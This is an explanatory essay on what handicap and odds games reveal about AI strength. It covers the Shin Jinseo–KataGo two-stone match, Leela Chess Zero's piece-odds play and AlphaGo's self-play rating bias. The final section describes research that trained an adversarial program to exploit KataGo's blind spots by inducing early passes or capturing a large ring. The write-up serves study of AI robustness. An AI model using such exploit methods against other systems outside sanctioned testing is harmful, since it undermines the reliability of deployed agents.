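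The second game lasted about 4 hours 50 minutes, and KataGo could have used at most 48 minutes of that on its 145 moves. Shin therefore averaged about 100 seconds a move and did not use up his five hours. He could spend several minutes on a critical move, which he could not have done under a limit of one minute a move.

So the 500 points combine the effects of a better human, more human time, less computer time, a different program and luck. The FineArt record makes it less likely that two stones is an easy handicap for professionals in general. It does not show how much each condition contributed, because no known set of games varies one while holding the others fixed.

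### The winning margin as evidence

The rating formula counts a win by 11.5 points the same as a win by half a point, though the larger margin seems more impressive. Morse says that professionals who beat FineArt usually win by 0.5 or 1.5 points, and he doubts that anyone has beaten it by 11.5.

Shin started each game with a lead of 18.5 points. In the first game he lost all of it, and probably more, before resigning. He lost 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third. Counting the first game as 18.5 gives an average loss of about 13 points per game, close to the value of one full stone.

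Such numbers could narrow the estimate. Suppose the number of points Shin gives back varies randomly from game to game with a standard deviation of 10. Three games then determine his average to within about 11 points, which puts the true average between 2 and 25. With an 18.5-point start, his chance of winning is then between 27 and 95 percent, equivalent to an Elo difference between −170 and +520. This interval is little more than half as wide as the one from wins and losses alone.

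But this treats every point lost as a sign of lesser skill, and Shin gave some away on purpose. A player who is far ahead prefers a simple game to a large win. Morse thinks Shin lost points in the third game mostly by choice, accepting slightly worse moves because they were less risky.

The second game shows how little those points can matter. By the time Shin cut off White's central stones at move 160, his lead had shrunk from 18.5 points to 6, yet KataGo's estimate of his winning chances had stayed at 99 percent. IT之家 reports that the cut increased his lead to 8 points but lowered the estimate to 98 percent. The estimate fell because the cut made the position more complicated. The cut therefore counts as a good move if Shin is judged by points, but as a small mistake if he is judged by winning chances.

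The estimate gives the chance of winning a game between players of KataGo's strength, not Shin's chance against KataGo. It began at 99 percent even in the game he lost, and professionals lose most of their games to FineArt from similar starting positions.

KataGo's margins are somewhat more informative than AlphaGo's would have been, because KataGo chooses moves to gain points as well as to win, even when it is behind. AlphaGo maximised only its chance of winning, so it gave away points when it was ahead. Still, KataGo's margin reflects both Shin's errors and his deliberate trades, and one cannot tell from the final score how much each contributed.

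Morse argues that the third game does not show that Shin could have kept it close with Black and no komi. Shin lost only 7 points in the whole game, which is about the lead he would have started with under those conditions. But with that smaller lead he could not have given up points to keep the game simple, so he would have had to play a different and harder game. The third game was also his best of the three.

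### How a far stronger program can be held at two stones

Many people who follow AI were surprised that KataGo lost to a human who had only one extra move and half a point of komi. They reasoned that AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1, its successor AlphaGo Zero beat that version 100–0, and KataGo is probably stronger than both. The 100–0 result alone implies a gap of at least 600 Elo points, using the one-in-twenty limit.

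The chain and the handicap give different results partly because they measure different things. A handicap in Go is a number of points, and an opponent using sound play can't gain more points against Shin than perfect play would. Elo measures how reliably one player beats another, which can keep increasing even when the difference in points is tiny.

An invented series of programs makes this concrete. The first loses 16 points a game compared with perfect play, and each later program halves that loss. The loss varies from game to game with a standard deviation equal to half its average. The last two columns give each program's lead over the first one, calculated in two ways:

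| Points lost per game to perfect play | Points gained on the first program | Elo lead, adding up the steps | Elo lead, playing the first program directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 257 | 257 |
| 4 | 12 | 514 | 442 |
| 2 | 14 | 771 | 547 |
| 1 | 15 | 1,028 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 1,285 | 627 |

Each program has the same odds of beating the previous one, because the average advantage and the random variation shrink together. The summed rating therefore rises by 257 points with each program, without limit, but the total gain in points on the board can never exceed 16. With an 18.5-point head start, the first program would be the favourite against every other program in the series, even one rated thousands of points higher.

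The direct results also level off, at about 650 Elo points, because the first program's own variation occasionally gives it a good enough game. A single-number rating built from a chain of programs can therefore greatly overstate how often the newest program would beat the oldest, or a human, even when it is calculated correctly. In real Go the series would also end. Scores are whole numbers before komi, so once two programs lose less than a point per game, the komi and the colours largely decide who wins.

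The same distinction applies to AI in general. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares developers who keep increasing their spending on computing power with developers on a fixed budget, who gain only from better hardware and algorithms. It proves that if a measure of performance has an upper limit, the gap between the two groups eventually shrinks to zero. If the measure has no limit, the gap can persist or grow. For well-behaved unbounded measures, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power.

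Fogelson and colleagues add that many bounded measures have an unbounded counterpart. A success rate stops at 100 percent, but the number of nines in it (99 percent, 99.9 percent, 99.99 percent) can keep rising. Each halving of the error rate adds less to the success rate than the one before, but adds the same amount to the number of nines. Points lost to perfect play and summed Elo ratings are related in much the same way. Which measure matters depends on the question, since a handicap match measures skill in points and a title match measures it in wins.

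### Is KataGo within one stone of perfect play?

This explanation works only if Shin is close enough to perfect play for two stones to cover most of the gap. Morse thinks KataGo is within one full stone, or 14 points, of perfect play, and perhaps within half that. Shin gave back about 13 points per game, so he would be at most about 27 points from perfect play. That is between a two-stone start (18.5 points) and a three-stone start (about 33 points). It is also close to an old saying that a top professional would need three stones against God.

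Morse's reason is that strong programs can barely beat each other. When KataGo plays itself, the errors are typically around a tenth of a point, too small for a human to notice. His figures are at least consistent, since losing 0.1 points on each of 140 moves adds up to 14 points. But KataGo or a similar program has to judge the size of those errors. Programs trained in similar ways could share a misjudgement worth many points, and games between them would not reveal it. Shin has pointed out moves in his own games where he thinks KataGo's recommendation is wrong.

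KataGo's win rates give another reason for doubt. They imply that the final scores of games between two copies of KataGo vary by 7 to 9 points, but many independent errors of a tenth of a point would make them vary by only a few points. Either KataGo sometimes makes much larger errors, or its win rates understate how often big leads win.

Before the match, gennan too had placed the best programs one stone from perfection. He assumed that a world champion is 10 dan and a program 12 dan. From those ranks, the European formula predicts that the human wins only 5.5 percent of two-stone games and has less than a 1 percent chance of winning at least two games out of three. The result is therefore evidence against his exact ranks, but the formula would have predicted an even contest if KataGo had been half a rank weaker in this match, or Shin half a rank stronger.

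A direct test would set KataGo as it played in July against the same program with hundreds of times more computing power, at various komi. Its distance from perfect play would be at least the number of points that made the games even, and could be larger because the extra search might not correct every misjudgement.

### The effect of time and settings

The rival explanation is that the organisers weakened KataGo. It had 20 seconds a move on four consumer graphics cards released in 2020, and it could not compute during Shin's turns. Using those turns in the second game would have added about 100 seconds a move, giving it six times as much computing time in total, though it would have wasted some of that on replies Shin did not choose. People who ran KataGo for longer at home got different moves in some positions. Morse thinks that in handicap mode, KataGo would have made the central fight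 harder and could have won the game.

Shin won the second game by 4.5 points, so settings worth five more points to KataGo would have been enough to reverse the game and the match. If winning margins have a standard deviation of 10 points, a five-point change turns an even contest into one the favourite wins 69 percent of the time.

Handicap mode also weakens the argument from perfect play. A perfect player that assumes perfect replies has no reason to set traps, which can make it poor at catching up against a human. Lantz compares this to poker, where unexploitable play wins less money from a weak opponent than play that targets his mistakes. A program built to steer Shin towards positions he handles badly could take more points from him than a perfect player would, and so could give him a larger handicap than his distance from perfect play suggests.

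The two explanations are compatible. The limit in points explains why the break-even handicap for the best human is probably two or three stones rather than nine, and the settings may explain why Shin came out ahead at two. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a video course on the match, says the organisers chose the stones and the time advantage to give both sides roughly equal chances. The result is consistent with that aim, but Yonhap reported that most experts had expected Shin to lose the match and would have counted a single win as a success.

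The sponsors hope to hold a match every year. Morse says the next one may keep two stones but turn on handicap mode and let KataGo think during the human's turns. Shin also wants harder conditions, as he says in 이데일리's *"AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026). But if both settings change at once, a different result will not show which one mattered. With three games in each match, the margin of error on the difference between the two results is about 560 Elo points, even if Shin's strength stays the same.

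KataGo is open source, so researchers could measure the effect of the extra thinking time far more precisely by running thousands of games between copies of the program. Handicap mode is harder to test this way because it works by inducing errors in a weaker opponent, and a copy of KataGo with fewer playouts does not make the same errors as Shin.

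## Chess: what Leela's games at piece odds measure

Volunteers working on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine usually called Leela, train versions of it specifically to give odds, starting without a knight, a rook or a queen and recovering against a human. By 6 December 2025, these versions had played more than a million games on Lichess, a free chess server.

Converting the results of Leela's games at piece odds to a level in even games requires knowing how many rating points the missing piece is worth. That value changes with the players' strength, their thinking time and the program's training.

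### From rook players to Leela

In the 18th and 19th centuries people often played chess for money, and masters gave odds so that amateurs would accept the bet. A "rook player" was someone who needed odds of a rook against a master. Material odds became less common once chess clocks made it easy to give the stronger player less time instead. Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster, adds that ordinary players became too good for masters to give them a piece.

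Engines revived the practice. In 2007 the engine Rybka beat grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest while giving him a pawn in every game. At knight odds, however, Rybka lost 4–0 in 2008 to John Meyer, a FIDE Master (a title two steps below grandmaster), and Komodo, an engine Kaufman co-wrote, lost 5–1 to grandmaster David Smerdon in 2020.

Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) announced the first Leela version for knight odds, which went online in November 2023. Grandmaster David Navara beat it 7–3 at blitz the next March. The team then retrained the network. Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) reports that the new version scored 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses in an unofficial match against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, played at 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move (15+10). Komodo's successor, Komodo Dragon, had scored 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses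 in three matches against other grandmasters at the same odds and time control.

Leela's score puts it 280 rating points above its opponent, and Komodo Dragon's puts it 120 below. Lenderman reportedly began playing too fast after ten games, so this 400-point gap probably overstates the difference between the programs. Still, much of the gap must come from how the programs play when they are a knight down.

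### What a missing piece is worth

Kaufman, who runs Leela's odds versions on his home computers, has valued the handicaps in both pawns and rating points. His latest pawn values, published in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, are based on how the odds versions score against people. If the f-pawn is worth 1, a knight is worth about 3, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 or slightly more, and a queen 8. He argues that the textbook values of 3, 3, 5 and 9 describe endgames and are misleading for a full board, where a rook in the corner does little for many moves.

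His rating values come from a table he published in 2024 for rapid games (10+10) on the site Chess.com. It lists the rating at which a stronger player could give each handicap and score 50 percent. Subtracting the weaker player's rating gives the handicap's value:

| Weaker player | f-pawn | Knight | Rook | Queen for knight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 77 | 349 | 488 | 782 |
| 1800 | 95 | 442 | 635 | 1,078 |
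| 2000 | 117 | 570 | 846 | 1,604 |

In the last column, the stronger side gives up its queen and the weaker side gives up a knight. Kaufman says the table's ratings above 2900 apply only to engines, and he puts perfect play at 4000. The figures change so smoothly up to 4000 that they probably come from a formula rather than from separate counts of games.

His evidence includes decades of teaching. In 2008, when he was rated about 2400, he wrote that he broke even at knight odds with students rated around 1800. He valued a knight at roughly 1,000 rating points when the weaker player was an International Master (the title just below grandmaster), and at perhaps 50 between average eight-year-olds.

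A knight is worth more rating points between stronger players because their errors swing the game less. Suppose a knight is a head start of 3 pawns, and errors on both sides then swing the game by a random amount. On Elo's normal curve, a knight worth 50 points implies typical swings of about 17 pawns, or two queens, while a knight worth 1,000 points implies swings of less than one pawn. Beginners' errors typically matter far more than a missing knight, but a master who starts a knight ahead usually stays ahead.

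Less thinking time also makes the swings bigger. Kaufman estimates that the same two players need about twice the handicap in a three-minute game as in a slow one. Changing the clock therefore changes what the handicap is worth, so the two effects can't simply be added together.

Labelle's curve in the *Elo Win Probability Calculator* values a pawn at about 200 rating points near a rating of 2050, compared with Kaufman's 117. Labelle's figure is not an independent check on Kaufman's, because Labelle used estimates from Kaufman, a grandmaster.

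Ordinary game databases can't settle the matter either. *How some common material imbalances affect your win-rate* describes counting results by player rating in 100 million Lichess games after one side gained a clean pawn or piece. But Chess for All Ages' *A Pawn Equals 200 Rating Points* (2013) quotes Kaufman on the flaw in such counts. A player may be a pawn up because he has been outplaying his opponent, which makes the pawn look too valuable, or because the opponent sacrificed it for an attack, which makes it look less valuable than it is.

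Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* gives a simpler rule, that each point of material Leela gives up lowers its level by about 70 Elo, counting a queen as 9, a rook as 4.6 and a knight as 3. By that rule, giving full queen odds should lower Leela's level by 210 Elo more than giving queen for knight. But the same post puts the gap at over 400. Leela Chess Zero's earlier *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated Leela's rapid level at 2250 when giving queen for knight and 1800 when giving the full queen, a gap of 450.

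Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, played Leela at two of the handicaps, so his results can be used to compare them. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that he lost 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds, both at blitz. These scores put Leela 338 rating points ahead at knight odds and 130 ahead at rook odds, a difference of 208. The margin of error is about 300 points, and Nakamura had White in eight of the 14 rook games. For classical chess, Kaufman estimates that a player rated 2600 would break even with Leela at knight odds and one rated 2400 at rook odds, a similar difference of 200 points.

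### A program trained to play a piece down

An ordinary engine, like a perfect Go player, assumes perfect replies, so it has little reason to set traps when it is a piece down. It may also allow exchanges, which help the side with more material because the same deficit matters more when fewer pieces remain. Kaufman points out that being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that in odds games, creating and maintaining tension matters much more than playing the best moves, even if it means giving up more pawns.

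The team first used a setting called Contempt, which makes the engine play for complications against a weaker opponent. This worked well enough at knight odds, but the engine played worse as more pieces were removed. When a bishop was missing, the network evaluated positions as if the bishop were still there.

The next step was to train new networks, a process that a developer describes in Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. One network plays a piece down against another that imitates human moves, and the two never swap colours. The network being trained therefore learns to play a piece down with one colour and like a human with the other, which lets the search look for moves that people tend to answer badly. Early versions used about 100,000 games, and later ones used 400,000 or more.

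The third change was to the search itself. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, found that Leela's ordinary search got worse at queen odds when it examined more than about 800 positions a move. With more search it found the refutation of each trap and stopped setting it. Joshi's version searches the opponent's replies normally up to a small limit, then freezes how often it considers each reply. Beyond that point it keeps looking deeper for its own best moves, while the imagined opponent keeps making the mistakes of a shallow search. Against a fixed opponent at queen odds, the two versions won these shares of their games:

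| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

If we treat these percentages as scores, the two searches are about 450 Elo points apart when each examines 20,000 positions. Joshi reports a gain of about 150 points against people online.

Strength in even games doesn't rise in step with strength at odds. In Joshi's even games, lowering the limit led to more objectively bad moves. An odds version of Leela is therefore a different competitor from the regular engine. Two programs could be equal in ordinary chess but hundreds of rating points apart when playing without a knight, so the effect of giving odds depends on the program as well as the piece. Adding the rating value of a knight in human games to Leela's performance rating at knight odds doesn't give the even-game rating of either the regular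 engine or the odds version.

The training seems to exploit more than human quirks. Kaufman tests new versions against programs that imitate people and finds little difference between giving odds to a 2500-rated human and to an imitator of the same strength. He expects the advantage over a normal engine to shrink against conventional opponents, but not disappear.

### A rook down in Jerusalem

Nineteen players each played two classical games (90+30) against Leela at a chess club in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. They mostly used real boards and entered their moves online. Prize money for wins and draws gave them a reason to try hard, and the supervised setting ruled out computer help. Leela moved at blitz speed, and a single graphics card handled up to 12 games at once.

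Seventeen of the players, rated from 1900 to 2463, took rook odds in a total of 31 games. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, which is 22 points out of 31. Its performance rating was

2166 + 400 × log10(22 / 9) = 2166 + 155 = 2321

Kaufman compared this with blitz games, mostly at 3+2, that the same version had played since February against grandmasters in the world's top 50. It won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, for 44.5 points out of 59:

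2714 + 400 × log10(44.5 / 14.5) = 2714 + 195 = 2909

Both of Kaufman's figures are correct. They differ by 588 points, which he rounds to 600 and attributes to the time control. People play worse in blitz, but their ratings stay about the same because they are playing each other. A program that plays equally well at both speeds therefore gets a higher rating against them in blitz. Kaufman puts the usual difference in quality between blitz and classical chess at about 500 points, and suggests that odds play increases it.

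The event also included a few games at other odds. Leela won both knight-odds games, one against the top-rated player. Kaufman says that win confirms a break-even level of around 2600, but a single game is weak evidence. At two-knight odds, Leela won one game, drew three and lost one, for a performance rating of 1743. A computer crash caused one of the draws, and counting that game as a win would raise the rating to 1813.

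### Is the clock worth 600 points?

One thing about the comparison is clean. Leela played at blitz speed in both sets of games, so nearly all of the difference in thinking time was on the human side. But the humans were different people, and there were few games. Computing the spread from the wins, draws and losses gives these intervals:

| Rook-odds games | Average opponent | Leela's score | Performance | 95% interval |
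|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, all | 2166 | 71% | 2321 | 2220 to 2457 |
| Classical, titled players | about 2289 | 68% | 2417 | 2286 to 2601 |
| Classical, untitled players | about 2017 | 75% | about 2208 | 2058 to 2500 |
| Blitz, top-50 grandmasters | 2714 | 75% | 2909 | 2829 to 3014 |

The 588-point difference has a margin of error of about 143 points either way, so the usual figure of 500 also fits the results. Against the titled players alone, the difference is 492.

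The Jerusalem players were probably also stronger than their ratings. Twelve of the 17 were between 12 and 23 years old, and the ratings of improving young players tend to lag behind their skill. If the field was underrated by 100 points, Leela's classical performance rises to 2421 and the difference falls to 488. Kaufman makes this kind of correction for the two-knight games, three of which were against underrated juniors. He suspects the true break-even level there is near 2000 instead of 1743. His final estimate for rook odds is about 2400 instead of 2321. Subtracting 2400 from 2909 leaves 509 points, and the extra rating loss from playing at odds almost disappears.

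Leela's performance rating was also about 210 points higher against titled players than against untitled ones. Kaufman says this is normal for the odds versions. They treat the opponent as strong enough to score 50 percent, so they often allow an early draw by repetition when the human has a good position after the opening, and weaker players accept. Pablo Restrepo, rated 2082 on Lichess, posted three blitz draws at rook odds in which he closed the position and moved a knight or his king back and forth. Against a true 2909 player, he would be expected to score less than one point in a hundred games.

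In Jerusalem, however, titled players drew 5 of their 17 games and the others drew 3 of 14, so draws by weaker players don't explain the rise there. The 210-point rise has a margin of error of about 229, so it may be due to chance. If it were real and continued at the same rate, Leela would perform at around 2740 against top grandmasters in classical chess, and less than 200 points would be attributable to the time control. That extrapolation goes much too far beyond the data to be believed. But without classical games against the elite, or blitz games against the Jerusalem field, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the time control from the effect of the opponent.

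Games by the same player are better evidence. Grandmaster Awonder Liang played 14 games against Leela at knight odds in December 2024. He scored 2 points out of 10 at 3+2, and 2.5 out of 4 at the slower 8+3 and 10+5 time controls. The difference is equivalent to about 330 Elo points, but with only four slower games, the margin of error is more than 200 points.

Queen-odds games provide a larger sample. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Restrepo, 2025), Kaufman cites a survey of 3+2 games that put the break-even Lichess rating at 2767 when Leela had White and 2607 when it had Black. A leaderboard in Kaufman's *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* lists Leela with Black at 2105 for 15+10 games, about 500 points lower. This difference is approximate because the two figures come from different times and perhaps different scales. Extra time clearly helps the human by several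 hundred points in odds games. Kaufman suggests that it helps more than in even games, but this remains open.

### The 2026 challenges and one second per move

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win more games than they lost in 30 consecutive blitz games against Leela at queen-for-knight odds. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the time limit was initially 3+0, with 2+1 and 1+2 also allowed. Leela scored over 86 percent against International Masters and a grandmaster in the first 300 games, so he raised the limit to 3+1.

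Leela's performance was more than 100 points higher at the faster limits than at 3+1. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average, and in a 70-move game 3+1 gives a player 250 seconds, 39 percent more than the 180 seconds at 3+0. If all of the drop came from the clock, it amounts to over 200 points per doubling of time, compared with 130 in the Jerusalem comparison, which covers about 4.5 doublings. An extra second may matter more in blitz because a player with almost no time left can't convert even a large advantage. But most of the 3+1 games came after the players had practised at the faster limits, and practice would produce the same drop.

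Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated above 2700 in blitz, won the prize with a score of 20–14, after a losing record on his first day. No other entrant reached an even score at 3+1. The closest was International Master Felix Xie, with 25–32.

Xiong's win doesn't prove he is the stronger side at these odds, because the rules let people try again. Ignoring draws, a player with a 45 percent chance of winning each game has a 23 percent chance of winning more games than they lose over 30 games, and a slightly better than even chance of doing so at least once in three attempts.

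Leela's performance rating in the 3+1 games also depends on which rating list is used for its opponents. It was 2582 using their FIDE blitz ratings, 2614 using FIDE classical, 2860 using Lichess blitz and 3036 using Chess.com blitz, a span of 454 points for the same results.

The next challenge opened on 21 March, with odds of two knights and a time control of 3+0. The prize was for the first player to have at least ten wins and more wins than losses, counting every game since the start. Two knights are a slightly larger handicap than queen for knight, but Leela has a network trained for them, whereas in the first challenge it used one trained for rook odds. Its earlier results against people at two-knight odds were almost as good as at queen for knight. Kaufman expected that only a player of about Xiong's level would win.

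He chose blitz partly because it makes cheating easier to spot. In the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026), a programmer objected that blitz results prove little because people make too many simple blunders. Kaufman replied that a rating from 3+1 games would be several hundred points lower at long time controls. Anyone quoting such a rating should always include the time control.

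### What a million public games can't fix

Lichess publishes the games, so anyone can look for the break-even point at each handicap. The post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* did this for 14 handicaps, from two knights to a queen and both rooks, grouping the games by time control and by the human's rating. The author thinks the results make Leela look stronger than it is, partly because people stop or take on harder odds once they start winning, while those who keep losing play on.

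Stopping after a win biases the pooled record when players in a rating group have different chances of winning, as they do in any real group. Suppose half the players have a 50 percent chance against Leela and half have 10 percent, and everyone stops after one win. The first half play two games each on average and the second half play ten. Humans then win 17 percent of the pooled games, although the average player's chance is 30 percent. The error is about 130 Elo points, and collecting more games of the same kind would not reduce it.

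The post and its commenters name other problems:

- Leela moves quickly, and people tend to copy its pace, so they play worse than their ratings suggest.
- One user rated in the 1400s played more than a thousand games at the largest handicap and distorted that group's result.
- The games are unrated and a rematch is always available, so people may resign earlier than usual.
- The graphs combine games with Leela as White and as Black, though the developers estimate that the colour is worth about 100 points at odds.

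Ratings also predict results at odds less well than results in ordinary games. One grandmaster rated 2400 scored half a point in 15 queen-odds games at 3+2, though players rated 2350 are thought to score about 50 percent under those conditions. Xiong credited his prize partly to practicing one-minute games at queen odds.

In the comments, the author estimated Leela's rating at each handicap by fitting a curve to the results and finding where it crossed 50 percent. At the smaller handicaps, too few people were strong enough to reach 50 percent, so the author had to extend the curve beyond the data. The author guessed that all the estimates were a couple of hundred points too high and asked readers not to share the graph without that warning.

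## Go programs whose ratings depend on whom they played

A Go program's rating can be off by hundreds of points depending on who its opponents were, even in games without a handicap. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, got most of its rating from games against other programs, many of them other versions of AlphaGo. KataGo is far stronger than professionals in ordinary games, yet in 2022 it lost most of its games against a program that amateurs could beat.

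### Ten games with Fan Hui

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a tournament between AlphaGo, several of its variants and five older Go programs, played at about five seconds a move. To put the programs on a human scale, the team added ten games against Fan Hui, the European champion, and fixed his rating at 2908.

Fan played AlphaGo twice a day for five days in October 2015. In the formal games, each side had an hour followed by three overtime periods of 30 seconds. The informal games had only the overtime periods. AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0 and the informal ones 3–2. Fan may have done better in fast games, but the evidence is thin, because if AlphaGo's two losses had fallen at random among the ten games, there would still be a two in nine chance that both were in informal games.

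The rating calculation ignored the difference in time and counted all ten games equally. Eight wins out of ten correspond to a lead of 241 points, which would put AlphaGo at 3149, close to its published rating of 3140. These ten games therefore set the level of the whole list relative to people. The exact 95 percent interval for eight wins in ten runs from −39 to +635 points, so another ten games could have moved every program on the list up or down by hundreds of points without changing the gaps between them.

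A version of AlphaGo running on a single machine won 494 of its 495 even games against the older programs. To get closer contests, the team gave three of them four handicap stones. AlphaGo then won 77 percent of games against Crazy Stone, 86 percent against Zen and 99 percent against Pachi. White kept the komi, so four stones were worth three extra moves instead of the usual three and a half. The team rated each program with stones as a separate competitor:

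| Program | Rating without stones | Rating with four stones | Points per extra move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 1929 | 2526 | 199 |
| Zen | 1888 | 2413 | 175 |
| Pachi | 1298 | 1756 | 153 |

An extra move is worth more to the stronger programs, as it is to stronger people.

In the same games, AlphaGo's lead over a variant of itself was about 500 points when the two played each other, but only about 200 when measured by their results against other programs. The variant lacked the value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. The full program beat it 95 percent of the time, a lead of 512 points. Both also played Crazy Stone with four handicap stones, and the full program won 77 percent of those games and the variant 53 percent, a difference of 189 points. Against Zen with four stones, the difference was 192. The margins of error, about 100 and 130 points, are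 too small to explain the discrepancy.

### From AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero

The version that played Lee Sedol in March 2016, AlphaGo Lee, won 4–1. That also corresponds to a 241-point lead, with an exact interval from −161 to +918. In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself. After three days of training it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 with two hours a side, the time limit of the match in Seoul. A larger AlphaGo Zero then trained for 40 days, and the ratings are for that one:

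| Version | Rating | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3144 | 8–2 against Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3739 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Master | 4858 | 60–0 against top professionals online |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5185 | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

These ratings come from another tournament between programs at five seconds a move. The team added the matches with Fan and Lee because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". The ratings therefore include at most 15 games against people, all played by the two oldest versions of AlphaGo. The 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero is based entirely on games between programs.

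*Truth from Zero* (2017), a blog post, compares AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5185 directly with those of the best human players and finds a gap of over 1,500 points. With a gap of 1,500 points, a human would be expected to score about one point in 5,600 games. Master's 60–0 record against human players is direct evidence, but the rating calculation did not include it. That record alone gives a lower limit of 516 points for Master's lead over its opponents, and no upper limit.

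Silver had warned about such comparisons in a talk in May 2017, during AlphaGo's match with Ke Jie. According to Andy Okun, who reported from the event, Silver said that AlphaGo Fan could give four stones to programs like Zen and Crazy Stone, AlphaGo Lee could give three to AlphaGo Fan, and AlphaGo Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. He added that these advantages over other programs would not necessarily carry over to handicap games against people, which notes in the forum thread *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph* describe as a strong caveat. The October paper makes the same point about ratings in its remark on "self-play bias".

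He was right to be careful, because adding up the stones rates Master too high. Zen and Crazy Stone had reached 6 dan, so ten more stones would make Master 16 dan, while the forum poster gennan puts perfect play at about 13 dan. If the tests kept the komi, as in 2016, the stones amount to seven extra moves, which would make Master 13 dan, about the level of perfect play. But Master was not perfect, since AlphaGo Zero later beat it 89–11.

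Professionals at the event suggested that the discrepancy arose partly because AlphaGo gives away points when it is ahead, so a version that receives three stones may let its opponent catch up. The day before, AlphaGo had let Ke Jie finish within half a point. Master's training is probably a second reason. It learned from games that its predecessors had played against themselves, which contained many of the positions and mistakes typical of those programs, whereas people make different mistakes.

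Handicap games against people avoid this problem. The International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones* reports that Tencent's program FineArt won 30 of 34 two-stone games against professionals in January 2018. That is a lead of 350 points even with the handicap, with an interval from 176 to 523. With two stones worth 450 to 843 points, FineArt would be roughly 800 to 1,200 points ahead in even games. This range is wide and applies to a different program, but it is based entirely on games involving humans.

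KataGo's own ratings have drifted much further from any human scale. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested two KataGo networks with self-play ratings of about 13,489 and 7,098. Taken literally, these ratings imply that the stronger network would lose to the weaker about once in ten million billion games. The stronger network's rating is also about 8,300 points above AlphaGo Zero's, but that gap doesn't measure how much better it is, because the two lists have different zero points.

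Husna and Müller also measured KataGo without using opponents' ratings, by comparing its moves with those of a program that solves certain endgames exactly. On 22 hard problems, each with one or two correct moves, the strong network with a small search chose a correct move 74 percent of the time and the weak one 44 percent. In a set of mostly easier, theoretically won positions, the strong network kept the win against the exact solver 90.8 percent of the time. Such a test covers only a small part of Go, but its scores do not depend on which other players are rated.

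### A program trained to beat KataGo

The problems above concern the size of the gap between players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that even the players' ranking can depend on who plays whom. They trained an opponent, which they call an adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

A program like KataGo normally trains against itself, but the adversary played fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves in those games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The team could run that network on any position but did not use its internal weights. Because the adversary started from random play, it first faced early, weak versions of KataGo. As it began to win, it moved on to stronger versions and then to versions with more search.

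The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo used. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The team then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

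Training a new adversary against this repaired KataGo took about 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo and produced a different attack. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary's results depend on how many continuations KataGo examines per move, a number called visits. The last column converts each score to rating points, using the one-in-twenty limit for the clean sweep:

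| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins | Adversary's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% | at least 1,017 |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% | 539 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 263 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 164 |

The first two rows are for KataGo with the passing repair, and the last two are for KataGo without it. The repair makes little difference, since the adversary won 97.3 percent of games without it at 4,096 visits. The team estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at that setting. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps KataGo, but the adversary still won most games at every setting the team tried.

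The adversary is not good at Go. Amateurs beat it, and its games against novices during a month on the KGS server confirmed that it is weak. Without further training, it won only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other programs stronger than any human.

People could learn the adversary's attack, though, and they used it against other programs more successfully than the adversary did. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

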